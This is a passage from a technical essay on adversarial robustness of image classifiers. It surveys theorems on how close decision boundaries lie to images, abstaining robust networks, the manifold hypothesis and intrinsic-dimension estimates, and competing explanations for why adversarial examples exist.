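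The proof is short. Suppose f labels image a "cat" and image b "dog". Draw a straight line from a to b, which stays inside the cube, and mark a series of points along it, from a to b, with gaps smaller than ε. The first point has the label "cat" and the last one doesn't, so somewhere along the line two neighbouring points have different labels. Each of them lies in the other's ε-ball, so f is not locally robust at either. On the finite grid of 256 levels, the same proof works by changing one value by one level at a time, as long as ε is at least 1/255. (A smaller ball contains only its own centre.)

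This holds regardless of how f works or how it was trained. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves several results of this kind and concludes that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-trivial classifier. This is right if certifying means proving robustness at every point of the input space. A verifier's proof for one test photograph is still valid, but it covers only the ball around that photograph.

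An obvious reply is that boundaries have to be somewhere, and that they do no harm in places where no real image ever appears. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turn this reply into a definition by letting the classifier abstain. A classifier F that can return ⊥ is ε-globally robust if, for all x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε,

F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥

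The line from the cat to the dog now has to cross a band at least ε wide where the label is ⊥, and any two points within ε of each other that both have labels from the task's list have the same label.

To build such a classifier, they start with an ordinary network. Let y_i be its score for class i at x, and let K_i be an upper limit on how much this score can change per unit of distance. If j is the class with the highest score, the network computes one extra score for ⊥:

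y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε ]

The score y_⊥ represents the worst case within the ball, where another class's score rises and the top class's score, y_j, falls as fast as possible. If y_⊥ is above y_j, the network abstains by returning ⊥. Suppose "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3, and the limit on how fast each score can change is 2. With ε = 0.4, y_⊥ is 3 + (2 + 2) × 0.4 = 4.6, so the network answers "cat". With ε = 0.6, y_⊥ is 5.4, so the network returns ⊥.

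Running this check with ε/2 makes the classifier ε-globally robust. Two points within ε of each other can't pass the check with different labels, because the original network would then have to assign both labels to their midpoint, which is within ε/2 of each point.

This ⊥ means something different from the human oracle's ⊥. The network abstains near its own boundaries, wherever they are, so static deep inside the "cat" region still gets the label "cat", while a clear photograph near a boundary gets ⊥. Leino and colleagues would ideally have only points off the data manifold (the surface near which natural images are supposed to lie) receive ⊥, but the definition doesn't require this. Even a classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition. Training therefore has to limit abstention, which it does by penalising ⊥ on training images, for which ⊥ is never the correct answer. On MNIST,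 this method gave correct and provably robust answers for 63% of test images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a variant without abstention, in which either label is acceptable in a strip between two classes. It gives the example of a function whose two class scores tie along a whole interval. It also remarks that only very artificial functions behave like this, so an ordinary network is unlikely to satisfy the condition by chance.

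*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that abstention has a drawback. An attacker who can no longer get a picture of a cat classified as a dog may still be able to get it classified as "don't know". This is acceptable if a person can check the rejected pictures, but much less so if a car has to react to a stop sign.

### Nearly every image is close to a boundary

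The proof with the line gives only two bad points for each pair of images. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, later published as *Fundamental Limits on the Robustness of Image Classifiers* (2023), Dai and Gifford (2021) proved that such points are extremely common. If they were rare, one could still measure stability over X and accept a score slightly below 100%.

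Dai and Gifford's theorem covers any classifier on images of n × n pixels with h channels and a finite number of brightness levels. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. Two classes can't both contain more than half of the images, so at most one class is too large to be interesting. For any c > 0, the share of images in an interesting class that keep their label under every change to 2 + c·√h·n channel values is below 2e^(−2c²).

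For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 224 and h is 3. Setting 2e^(−2c²) to 0.01 gives c ≈ 1.63 and a limit of about 634 changes. So for at least 99% of the images in the class, changing at most 634 of the 150,528 values (0.4%) can move the image out of the class. For CIFAR-sized images the limit is about 92 of 3,072 values (3%), so the share shrinks as images get larger.

The proof treats images as points in a Hamming graph, where two images are linked if they differ in exactly one channel value. The number of steps between two images is therefore the number of values in which they differ. Let C be the class, and let its core be the images for which every image within 634 steps is also in C. An isoperimetric theorem, which gives a minimum for how much a set grows when its neighbours are added, implies that the set of all images within 634 steps of the core is at least 100 times the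 size of the core. This larger set lies inside C, so the core is at most 1% of C.

A simple example makes such rapid growth easier to believe. We can call an image "dark" if fewer than half of its values are above mid-grey, and "bright" if more than half are. A random image has 75,264 values above mid-grey, give or take about 194. Changing at most a few hundred values would therefore make almost any dark image bright, even though a dark image could in principle need about 75,000 changes.

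Dai and Gifford use a similar classifier, which adds up all the values, to show that their limit can't be improved much. At least half of its dark images keep their label under any change to 46 values. The theorem shows that no class can have half its images withstand any change to 325 values, so the true limit for all classifiers lies between these figures.

In ℓ2 distance, 99% of the images in an interesting class are within about 6.3 of an image outside it, while two random images of this size are about 158 apart. Shifting every value by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, moves an image by about 6.1 in ℓ2, so 6.3 is comparable to the changes usually studied, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the change is spread so evenly. About 3.3 of the 6.3 comes from crossing the boundary in a continuous cube, and the other 3.0 comes from rounding to 256 levels. As the number of brightness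 levels grows, the rounding part shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches 3.3, whatever the size of the image.

### What the theorem implies for human vision

The theorem applies however a classifier reaches its answers, so it also covers people. Dai and Gifford turn a person into a classifier in the mathematical sense by imagining someone in a room with a screen. The person gives each new image one label or none, and a computer stores the answer and repeats it if the same image comes back. Dai and Gifford assume that at least half of all possible images, including those that look like static, get no label. The labelled images, which are R for this one person, are then an interesting class, so 99% of them would become unrecognisable after a change to at most 634 values.

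This sounds absurd because people think of R as a collection of clear pictures, when clear pictures are probably a tiny minority of it. Changing 0.4% of the values in a sharp photograph of a dog would hardly hide the dog, but the theorem counts every member of R equally. Suppose a viewer can just make out a figure when 600 values are set correctly and the rest can be anything. A clearer version that needs 1,000 correct values leaves 400 fewer values free, so there are 256^400, or about 10^963, times fewer images of it. Any further gain in clarity makes images rarer in the same way, so most of R may well consist of barely recognisable figures in static.

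If so, a uniform average over R still isn't a good measure. It avoids the problem of missing labels, but it would mostly measure a classifier's accuracy on the faintest images that people can still name. A useful test on R needs some other way of choosing images, such as asking people to draw or photograph things.

Dai and Gifford connect the theorem with line drawings. They add a thin outline of a parachute to a photograph and to random static, and the parachute is visible in both. From examples like this they conclude that a vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to all small changes. They are right about images whose whole content is a thin outline, but it doesn't follow that a classifier should change its answer when someone alters a photograph in ways that no viewer would notice.

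### Whether such limits reach natural images

A theorem about natural images has to weight each image by how often the data process produces it. Shafahi and colleagues do this for the continuous cube. Let U be the highest probability density of a class relative to a uniform spread, so that U = 1 for pure static and U is larger for data that crowds into a small part of the cube. If the classifier assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

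1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For static with U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%, whatever the number of pixels.

For photographs, the formula guarantees almost nothing because U is so large. If natural CIFAR-10 images fill only about 10^−5086 of the cube, their density must somewhere be at least 10^5086 times the uniform density. The formula then gives a value below zero, which guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 43. Two random grids in this cube are only about 23 apart, and the usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for classes whose density never exceeds about 15 times the uniform density.

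Shafahi and colleagues recognise that their theorem can fail to cover highly concentrated data. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which spreads the data over a larger volume, and then looking for adversarial examples of the noisy images. But even with noise of up to 8/255 per value, the natural images would still fill at most about 10^−1382 of the cube, and the guarantee would begin only at an ε of about 22.

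Their experiments are more informative about real data. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this doesn't change the basic difficulty of the problem, since the smallest change that fools every classifier grows in proportion to the images. They then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the number of dimensions can't be the main reason. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images lowers U and therefore the best achievable robustness. Given the numbers above, their theorem doesn't establish this for CIFAR-10, though it may be true. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance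 measure.

Fawzi and colleagues avoid the volume problem by assuming that a generative model produces the data. The model turns a list of random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into an image. If any change to the list changes the image by at most L times as much, and no class contains more than half of the generated images, then at least 80% of the generated images are within a distance of 2L of another that the classifier labels differently. The argument is again isoperimetric, but it applies to the lists of numbers, so the differently labelled images belong to the data and are not static.

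For a CIFAR-10 generator with d = 100, any classifier can be made to change its label for a quarter of all images by altering each image by at most 10% of its length. Real networks were much less robust. An adversarially trained network changed its answer for a quarter of the images after a change of 0.2% of the image's length, or 0.83% if the altered image also had to come from the generator. The 10% limit is therefore too loose to explain why current networks fail.

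The theorem also relies on the prediction-change condition, so it counts label changes even when they are correct, as when a smooth generator gradually turns a cat into a dog. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people really are robust to small changes, no smooth model with a very large d can describe natural images. A model with a separate generator for each class would avoid this conflict with human robustness, because its images of cats need not lie close to its images of dogs.

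Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of model, but used the error-region condition instead and asked how robust a classifier can be if it already misclassifies a certain share of unaltered images. They generated pictures in ten ImageNet classes with BigGAN, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, and trained robust classifiers on them. The limits on robustness assume an error rate of at least 15%.

| ℓ2 distance | Theoretical limit on robust accuracy | Best trained classifier |
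|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3.0 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

At a distance of 2, the theoretical limit is only about 3 points below the 85% that such a classifier can reach without any attack, while the best trained classifier's accuracy fell to less than half. The calculation estimates how quickly the generators' images change by sampling, and Zhang and colleagues say this gives an underestimate. The true limits are therefore probably higher than those in the table, and the gaps larger. When the researchers required altered images to come from the generator, the classifiers did much better and came closer to the limit, so most of the successful attacks had used images that the generator doesn't produce.

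They conclude that the earlier claims of inevitability do not apply to real image distributions. Their evidence comes from generated images, and a generator that starts from 120 random numbers may produce less varied images than cameras do. Still, anyone who thinks that adversarial examples of photographs are unavoidable now has to explain why photographs would be so much more vulnerable than BigGAN's images.

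Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that concentrating the data in a small volume of the input space can make robustness possible. They also proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is because a robustly classified image has to be at least ε inside its region, and taking a layer of thickness ε off a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. For example, reducing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves about 4 parts in 10^14 of its volume.

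Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since cats and dogs could lie in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Suppose that each class k has a set S_k which contains all but a share δ of its images, and that at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ even when an attacker can move each image by ε. When the sets are well separated, this classifier can simply give the label k to every point within ε of S_k. Its labels on the rest of X do not affect its robust accuracy.

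The CIFAR-10 count strongly supports the first half of this condition, because 10^−5086 is a tiny volume. It provides no evidence about separation, which depends on how far apart pictures of different classes are. The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't give a general method for finding one. Pal and colleagues mention human vision as a reason to think that natural images meet the condition, since people usually label altered photographs correctly.

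The word "concentration" has two nearly opposite uses in this area. In the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), concentration of measure means that a set of moderate probability, once slightly enlarged, contains nearly all the probability. This property makes adversarial examples hard to avoid, and uniform static is a clear example of it. Pal and colleagues call data concentrated when most of its probability fits into a small volume, which is not true of uniform static.

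The February 2026 theorem of Daniely and Mehalel on convolutional networks with random weights doesn't depend on the data distribution. It applies to any fixed input whose values are at most 1 in absolute value, including photographs, drawings and grids of static. If the input is chosen before the weights are drawn, the one-step attack succeeds with probability at least 95%. The proof doesn't use N, so N's small volume gives no protection. But the guarantee holds for one input at a time, so a particular random network may still give stable answers on some inputs.

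## Small neighbourhoods and the natural-image set

Standard robustness tests examine the ε-ball around each test photograph. The ball is a tiny part of the full input space X, but on CIFAR-10 it probably contains vastly more images than the whole natural-image set N. Nearly every input these tests cover is therefore an image that no camera would produce, even though it looks like the test photograph.

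### How many images an ε-ball holds

With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can change by up to 8 levels in either direction. This gives 17 choices per value and 17^3072 ≈ 10^3780 images in the ball. X contains about 10^7398 images, so the ball contains about 10^−3618 of X. The compression estimate suggests that N contains perhaps 10^2312 images. Even if all of them lay inside one ball, they would make up about one in 10^1468 of its images.

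The count ignores clipping, which keeps each value between 0 and 255. In the worst case, every value in the photograph is 0 or 255 and has only 9 choices, which still leaves about 10^2931 images. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, the other common choice for CIFAR-10, is smaller than the ℓ∞ ball and contains about 10^3000 images.

These numbers are easier to compare in bits. Seventeen choices per value amount to 4.09 bits, while CIFAR-10 photographs take about 2.5 bits per value on average. N could be as large as the ℓ∞ ball only if it included pictures that take at least 4.09 bits per value. Some very grainy or densely textured photographs may take that many, and the comparison would be weaker if N were defined broadly enough to include them.

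In a random image from the ball, a typical pixel value is 4 or 5 levels above or below its value in the photograph. The image looks like the same photograph with faint grain. People can easily label it, so it belongs to the recognisable-image set R even when it lies outside N.

The comparison with N does not hold for every kind of image. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) trained a network to estimate the probability density of ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and converted to greyscale. These images needed 4.20 bits per value, which suggests about 10^5180 natural images among 10^9860 possible ones. A ball of radius 8/255 holds about 10^5040 images of this size, which is fewer than N. The three colour values of a pixel usually carry much the same information, so a greyscale image has less repetition to compress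 and needs more bits per value.

The ball need not be full of natural images, because N is spread over the cube and the ball covers only one small part of it. But we can no longer determine what the ball contains by counting alone, because that depends on the shape of N near the photograph.

### The manifold hypothesis

The usual model of that shape is a manifold, which is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat up close. On a k-dimensional manifold, k numbers are enough to locate a point. For example, one collection has 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera's position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) differ between pictures, so the collection should lie on a three-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional cube.

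The manifold hypothesis extends this idea to natural images in general. Under this hypothesis, they lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The manifold's dimension k is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and D − k is its codimension.

Two common arguments for the hypothesis don't establish that N has a low dimension. The first is that random pixels practically never form a picture. This shows that N has a tiny volume, but so does the ε-ball, which fills only 10^−3618 of X and still extends in all 3,072 directions. The second is that every photograph has similar photographs around it, reached by changing the brightness or moving the camera. These changes give some directions in which N extends, but they don't rule out thousands of others.

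Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tried to measure k from the distances between images. If points spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface it multiplies the number by 4, and in k dimensions by 2^k. Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, and let m be the number of neighbours used. Then

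1/k ≈ (1/(m − 1)) · Σ ln(T_m / T_j), with j running from 1 to m − 1

Averaging the right-hand side over many images gives one estimate for a dataset. With 3 to 20 neighbours, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. Even the highest CIFAR-10 estimate, 26, implies a codimension of 3,046.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with BigGAN, varying only 10 of its 128 input numbers. The estimates were close to 10, as they should be. But those pictures come from a smooth function of a few numbers, and nobody knows whether photographs do. The method also assumes that images are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood.

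Other methods can give quite different estimates. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods. For the face pictures, whose dimension should be 3, the estimates run from 3.5 to 25.7. For MNIST images of the digit 1, they run from 7.9 to 84.7, although most are between 8 and 16.

A dimension of 26 is also hard to reconcile with the estimated size of N. If 26 numbers completely specified a CIFAR-10 picture, each would need about 10^89 distinguishable values to produce 10^2312 pictures. More plausibly, the 26 numbers describe coarse differences between pictures, and most of the 10^2312 comes from variations in fine grain and texture that move a picture slightly off the 26-dimensional surface. A dimension estimate based on neighbours describes the data at the scale of the gaps between photographs in the collection, which may be much larger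 than an ε-ball.

### Local dimension varies between photographs

Guth and colleagues measured dimension at a chosen scale instead. They start from an image x and add independent noise of variance t to every pixel, which gives a noisy image y. They then consider the best possible estimate x̂(y) of the original:

d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) · average of ‖x − x̂(y)‖²

If the natural images around x vary in only k directions, a good denoiser can remove the noise in all other directions. The remaining error is about k·t, so d_eff is about k.

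The results varied between photographs across almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096 dimensions for noise variances between 10^−9 and 10^−2. Photographs of small objects on blank backgrounds had low-dimensional neighbourhoods, while those full of dense texture had nearly full-dimensional ones, even at fairly large scales. Results at the lower end of the noise range are less reliable because the noise is smaller than the rounding of 8-bit pixels. However, a random point in the 8/255 ball corresponds to a variance of about 4 × 10^−4, which is well above the rounding.

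*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) offers a possible explanation. Earlier work found that 3 × 3 pixel patches from natural images lie near a two-dimensional surface, which supports the manifold hypothesis for small regions. But pixels that are far apart can be nearly independent, and independent quantities don't lie near a low-dimensional surface. In a picture of gravel, hundreds of distant patches can vary separately, so their dimensions add up.

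These measurements warrant caution. The network of Guth and colleagues gives every grid some positive density, so by construction it can't represent an exact surface. It also learns how the density changes from point to point, a method called score matching. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) notes that score matching assumes data of full dimension and should be expected to fail on a manifold. However, *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes work showing that diffusion models, which learn by removing noise at many levels, can learn low-dimensional distributions. Guth and colleagues also trained at many noise levels. Two of their networks, trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs, gave almost the same probability to each image, so the results are unlikely to be an accident of sampling, though both networks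 could share a bias.

If the measurements are roughly right, no single low-dimensional surface describes N at the scale of an ε-ball. Almost none of the ball around an image of a small object on a white background would be natural, whereas many points in the ball around a photograph of gravel may be about as natural as the photograph.

### Robustness on a tube

The manifold hypothesis is still useful as a simplified model, because it makes clear how much more robustness requires than accuracy. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that the images of each class i lie on their own manifold M_i. An attacker picks any point on it and moves that point by up to ε. The points within reach form a tube:

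M_i^ε = {x : the distance from x to M_i is at most ε}

A classifier is robust if it gives the label i everywhere in the tube around M_i. M_i has only k dimensions, so it has no volume in the D-dimensional input space, but the tube around it does. A classifier can therefore be right on the whole manifold and wrong on most of the tube. The higher the codimension, D − k, the more directions an attacker has for leaving the manifold.

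Adversarial training covers the balls around the training images, and these balls can miss nearly all of the tube. Almost all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer surface, as in a high-dimensional ball. If the manifold is flat and has codimension 3,046, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.9998ε from the manifold. A ball around a training image reaches a point that far out only if the image is within about 0.02ε of the point on the manifold nearest to it. The training images would have to be extraordinarily dense to cover this half of the tube.

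Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the covered share of the tube is at most

[π^(k/2) · Γ((D − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(D/2 + 1)] · ε^k · n / vol(M)

where n is the number of training points, vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a fixed number of points, this shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. One of their test problems has two parallel square planes with sides of length 20, a distance of 2 apart, and 450 training points on a regular grid. With ε = 1, the balls cover both planes completely. But the formula comes to about 3.5/D, so in 500 dimensions the balls cover at most 0.7% of the tube.

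Adversarial training with ε = 1 did badly on this problem. Attacks still found errors at distances below 1, and the distance needed fell as the codimension rose. Raising the number of training points to 6,498 helped, mainly at low codimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors with the original 450 training points.

The nearest-neighbour rule does well here because the region given each training point's label extends far from the manifold, at right angles to it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for two flat parallel sheets, a method guaranteed to be right only on the balls may need at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as nearest neighbours. With k = 26, the factor is 8,192.

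Real images are less favourable to the nearest-neighbour rule. On MNIST, the rule resisted attacks aimed at an adversarially trained network, sometimes better than the network itself. However, an attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled the rule but not the network. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) tries to combine the two methods by replacing each training image's ball with its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that image than to any other training image. The paper reports the best robustness on MNIST at the time and competitive results on CIFAR-10. Using Voronoi cells removes the need to choose ε, but the cells together fill all of X. Taken literally, the method therefore labels static too, and these labels are as arbitrary as any others based on the nearest photograph.

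Networks often generalise beyond their training data, so adversarial training can make them robust outside the training balls, even though the coverage theorem means this isn't guaranteed. The most robust network on the RobustBench list withstands attacks on about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test images, whose balls weren't used in its training. Robust accuracy doesn't have the same coverage problem. Each test image is a fresh point of N, so the average over test images estimates how often the ball around a random natural image is free of errors, which doesn't require covering the tube.

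The assumption of separate manifolds is also an idealisation. Guth and colleagues found that lowering a photograph's contrast raises its density, so any photograph can fade to plain grey and then into any other, such as a cat into a dog, without leaving the region of high density. Very faint photographs are rare despite their high density because they fill so little volume. But near plain grey the classes come arbitrarily close together, so no fixed ε separates them.

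### On-manifold and off-manifold errors

In this model, a classifier can make two kinds of error. An on-manifold error is a wrong label for a point on the data manifold, meaning a point the data process could produce. An off-manifold error is a wrong label for a point near the manifold but not on it. If natural images lie exactly on the manifold, test accuracy does not measure off-manifold errors.

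In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel credit Stutz and others with showing in 2019 that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele also made adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, and argued that these are simply generalisation errors. They used synthetic images with a known manifold, as well as images of letters, clothing and faces. Training on the on-manifold examples improved ordinary test accuracy, which fits their interpretation. They concluded that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

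Almost any small change moves an input off the manifold, so the fact that adversarial examples leave it is less informative than it sounds. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two circles in spaces of increasing dimension and measured the angle between adversarial changes and the directions perpendicular to the manifold. The last column of the table gives the share for random changes, which follows from geometry alone.

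| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random changes within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attacks are clearly biased towards directions perpendicular to the manifold, but at codimension 500 they are slightly less perpendicular than random noise. Image datasets seem to have codimensions in the thousands, so a nearly perpendicular change to an image is not evidence of such a bias.

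### The concentric spheres

Errors on the manifold can be just as close to the data and just as hard to detect by sampling. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a problem in which the manifold and the right answer are known. The data are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to determine which sphere a point is on, and its distance from the centre always gives the answer.

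They trained an ordinary network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. They then ran a version of PGD that puts the point back on its sphere after each step, so it remains valid data with the same label. The attack found errors, and the nearest one it could find from a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

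A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is the ellipsoid α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where z₁ to z₅₀₀ are coordinates. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if every α is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the α values were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so values that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can pick a point along one axis whose α is out of range, where no other value compensates for it. With unlimited new training points, the same kind of network learned a perfect boundary.

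Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for every classifier on this problem. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ^−1(p)/√D, where D is the number of dimensions and Φ^−1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10. Doubling the limit would require cutting the error rate to about 2 in a million. Shafahi and colleagues similarly proved that nearly every point on a sphere is a short distance from any set that isn't too small.

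The limit disappears if the classifier makes no errors, which is possible on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest number of training points. In high dimensions, two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and 1.64 if they are on different spheres. The distances between training points therefore show which points are on the same sphere.

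*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives a more general method for classes with a gap between them. It randomly divides the space into cells narrower than the gap, so that no cell contains both classes. It labels each cell with the original classifier's most common prediction for the data in that cell, which corrects isolated errors. Points near the edge of a cell remain vulnerable. The ε for which the method can guarantee robustness shrinks as the input dimension D grows, but if the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, the guarantee can depend on the manifold's dimension instead.

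The limit for spheres probably doesn't explain the weakness of image classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that contains 1% of the digits and is 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest error was only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow errors to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone is unlikely to explain adversarial examples in practice.

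On-manifold errors can be hard to find even if we call them "generalisation errors". Test accuracy counts them in principle, but in the spheres example, a tester who draws 20 million random points may not see any.

### Dimples or non-robust features

If geometry doesn't force image classifiers to make errors so close to photographs, something about training must produce them. Shamir and colleagues argue that a trained network's decision boundary lies almost on top of the image manifold. They describe a two-dimensional sheet of images floating halfway up a three-dimensional box, with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered across it. In their simulation, the boundary became a second sheet that nearly coincided with the first, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the two groups. Shallow dimples in the boundary take it just below the cats and just above the guacamole.

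They divide training into two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, each misclassified example pulls the boundary towards itself, which brings the boundary close to the manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends around individual groups of examples. Gentle bends are easier to learn than sharp ones, and shallow dimples are enough if the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold.

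In this model, a tiny push downwards is enough to move a cat picture into the vast region labelled "guacamole". The push looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the directions in which real pictures of guacamole lie. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which makes the boundary harder to learn and may reduce accuracy. This view of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is less hopeful than that of Stutz, Hein and Schiele.

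*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers a rival explanation. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* summarises it, some patterns in images help to predict the class, but tiny changes to the pixels can reverse them. People don't notice these non-robust features. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't discourage a network from using them, so an attacker can change the features without visibly changing the picture.

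Their main evidence is an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe for two classes. A network is first trained to tell cats from guacamole. Every cat picture is then altered slightly so that the network classifies it as guacamole, and every guacamole picture so that the network classifies it as a cat. A new network is trained only on the altered pictures, with these wrong labels. It has never seen anything that looks like a cat with the label "cat", yet it labels unaltered test pictures with good accuracy. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, one would expect the new network to learn nothing useful, or to learn the classes the wrong way round.

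Shamir and colleagues explain this result without referring to features. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack pushes each cat down by 2ε and each guacamole picture up by 2ε. The new network has to put the pushed-down cats on the guacamole side, so its boundary passes about ε above them. This is almost exactly where the first boundary was, ε below the original cats, so the new network labels the original cats "cat".

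The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts, and Shamir and colleagues say that theirs doesn't necessarily contradict the features account. But the accounts have different implications for unaltered photographs. If adversarial changes use predictive features, real cats and real guacamole should already differ, on average, in the patterns that the attack adds. If the changes are perpendicular to the manifold, real photographs should hardly vary in those directions. Comparing photographs along the directions that attacks use would test the accounts more directly than training on wrong labels.

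Shamir and colleagues object that the account based on robust and non-robust features leaves it unclear what makes a feature robust and how much the two kinds differ. Their own account assumes that images lie on a distinct sheet with an "above" and a "below", which is hard to reconcile with photographs whose neighbourhoods are nearly full-dimensional. It also explains little about errors on the manifold itself.

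The features account and the spheres may be more alike than *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests when it says that training is almost too clever in the first and seems rather dumb in the second. On the spheres, each squared coordinate is a weak clue to which sphere a point lies on, because it is on average 69% larger on the outer sphere, and an attacker exploits the clues that the network weighs too heavily. But the spheres also provide a perfectly reliable clue, the distance from the centre, which the network did not learn to use. Nobody has shown that photographs contain an equally simple clue that networks fail to use.

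### Adversarial examples and the rational numbers

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers (the fractions). A number drawn at random from a line is almost certainly not rational, but every point on the line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They suggested that adversarial examples are likewise too rare to turn up in a test set but lie very close to virtually every image in it.

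Taken literally, this can't be true of an ordinary network, because its scores change continuously with the input. If a wrong class has the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point, just as a correct class does in Leino and colleagues' check.

The region where one class has strictly the highest score is an open set, so each of its points lies in a small ball of points with the same label. The rational numbers are not an open set, since every interval around a fraction contains irrational numbers. A photograph that a network labels correctly with a clear lead also lies in a ball that contains no other label. Inputs with other labels therefore cannot be dense around it in the way the rational numbers are, because a dense set enters every ball, however small. A verifier identifies such a ball when it proves that no change of up to 1/255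 alters a label.

The regions are even simpler for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain that such a network divides the input space into convex pieces with flat sides and acts as a linear function on each. Apart from degenerate cases, the decision boundary consists of flat facets. There are finitely many pieces, so the network's errors form solid regions rather than scattered points.

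A region can be rare in the data and close to nearly all the data without being dense. Gilmer and colleagues give an example for MNIST in which a flat boundary divides the input space, perpendicular to a direction in which digits hardly vary. About one digit in 10,000 lies in the region beyond the boundary, yet the average distance from a digit to that region is 0.084.

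## Small neighbourhoods and the limits of human recognition

Robust accuracy depends on label constancy, the assumption that every point in an ε-ball has the same correct label as the image at its centre. If it is false, a benchmark can count a correct answer as an error. The assumption is uncontroversial for a change of one brightness step, but at ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞ distance, the ball around every image contains a plain mid-grey rectangle, which has no label. Label constancy therefore fails for every image by the time ε reaches 0.5, and for some images it fails at the values of ε that benchmarks use.

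### When a label stops being correct

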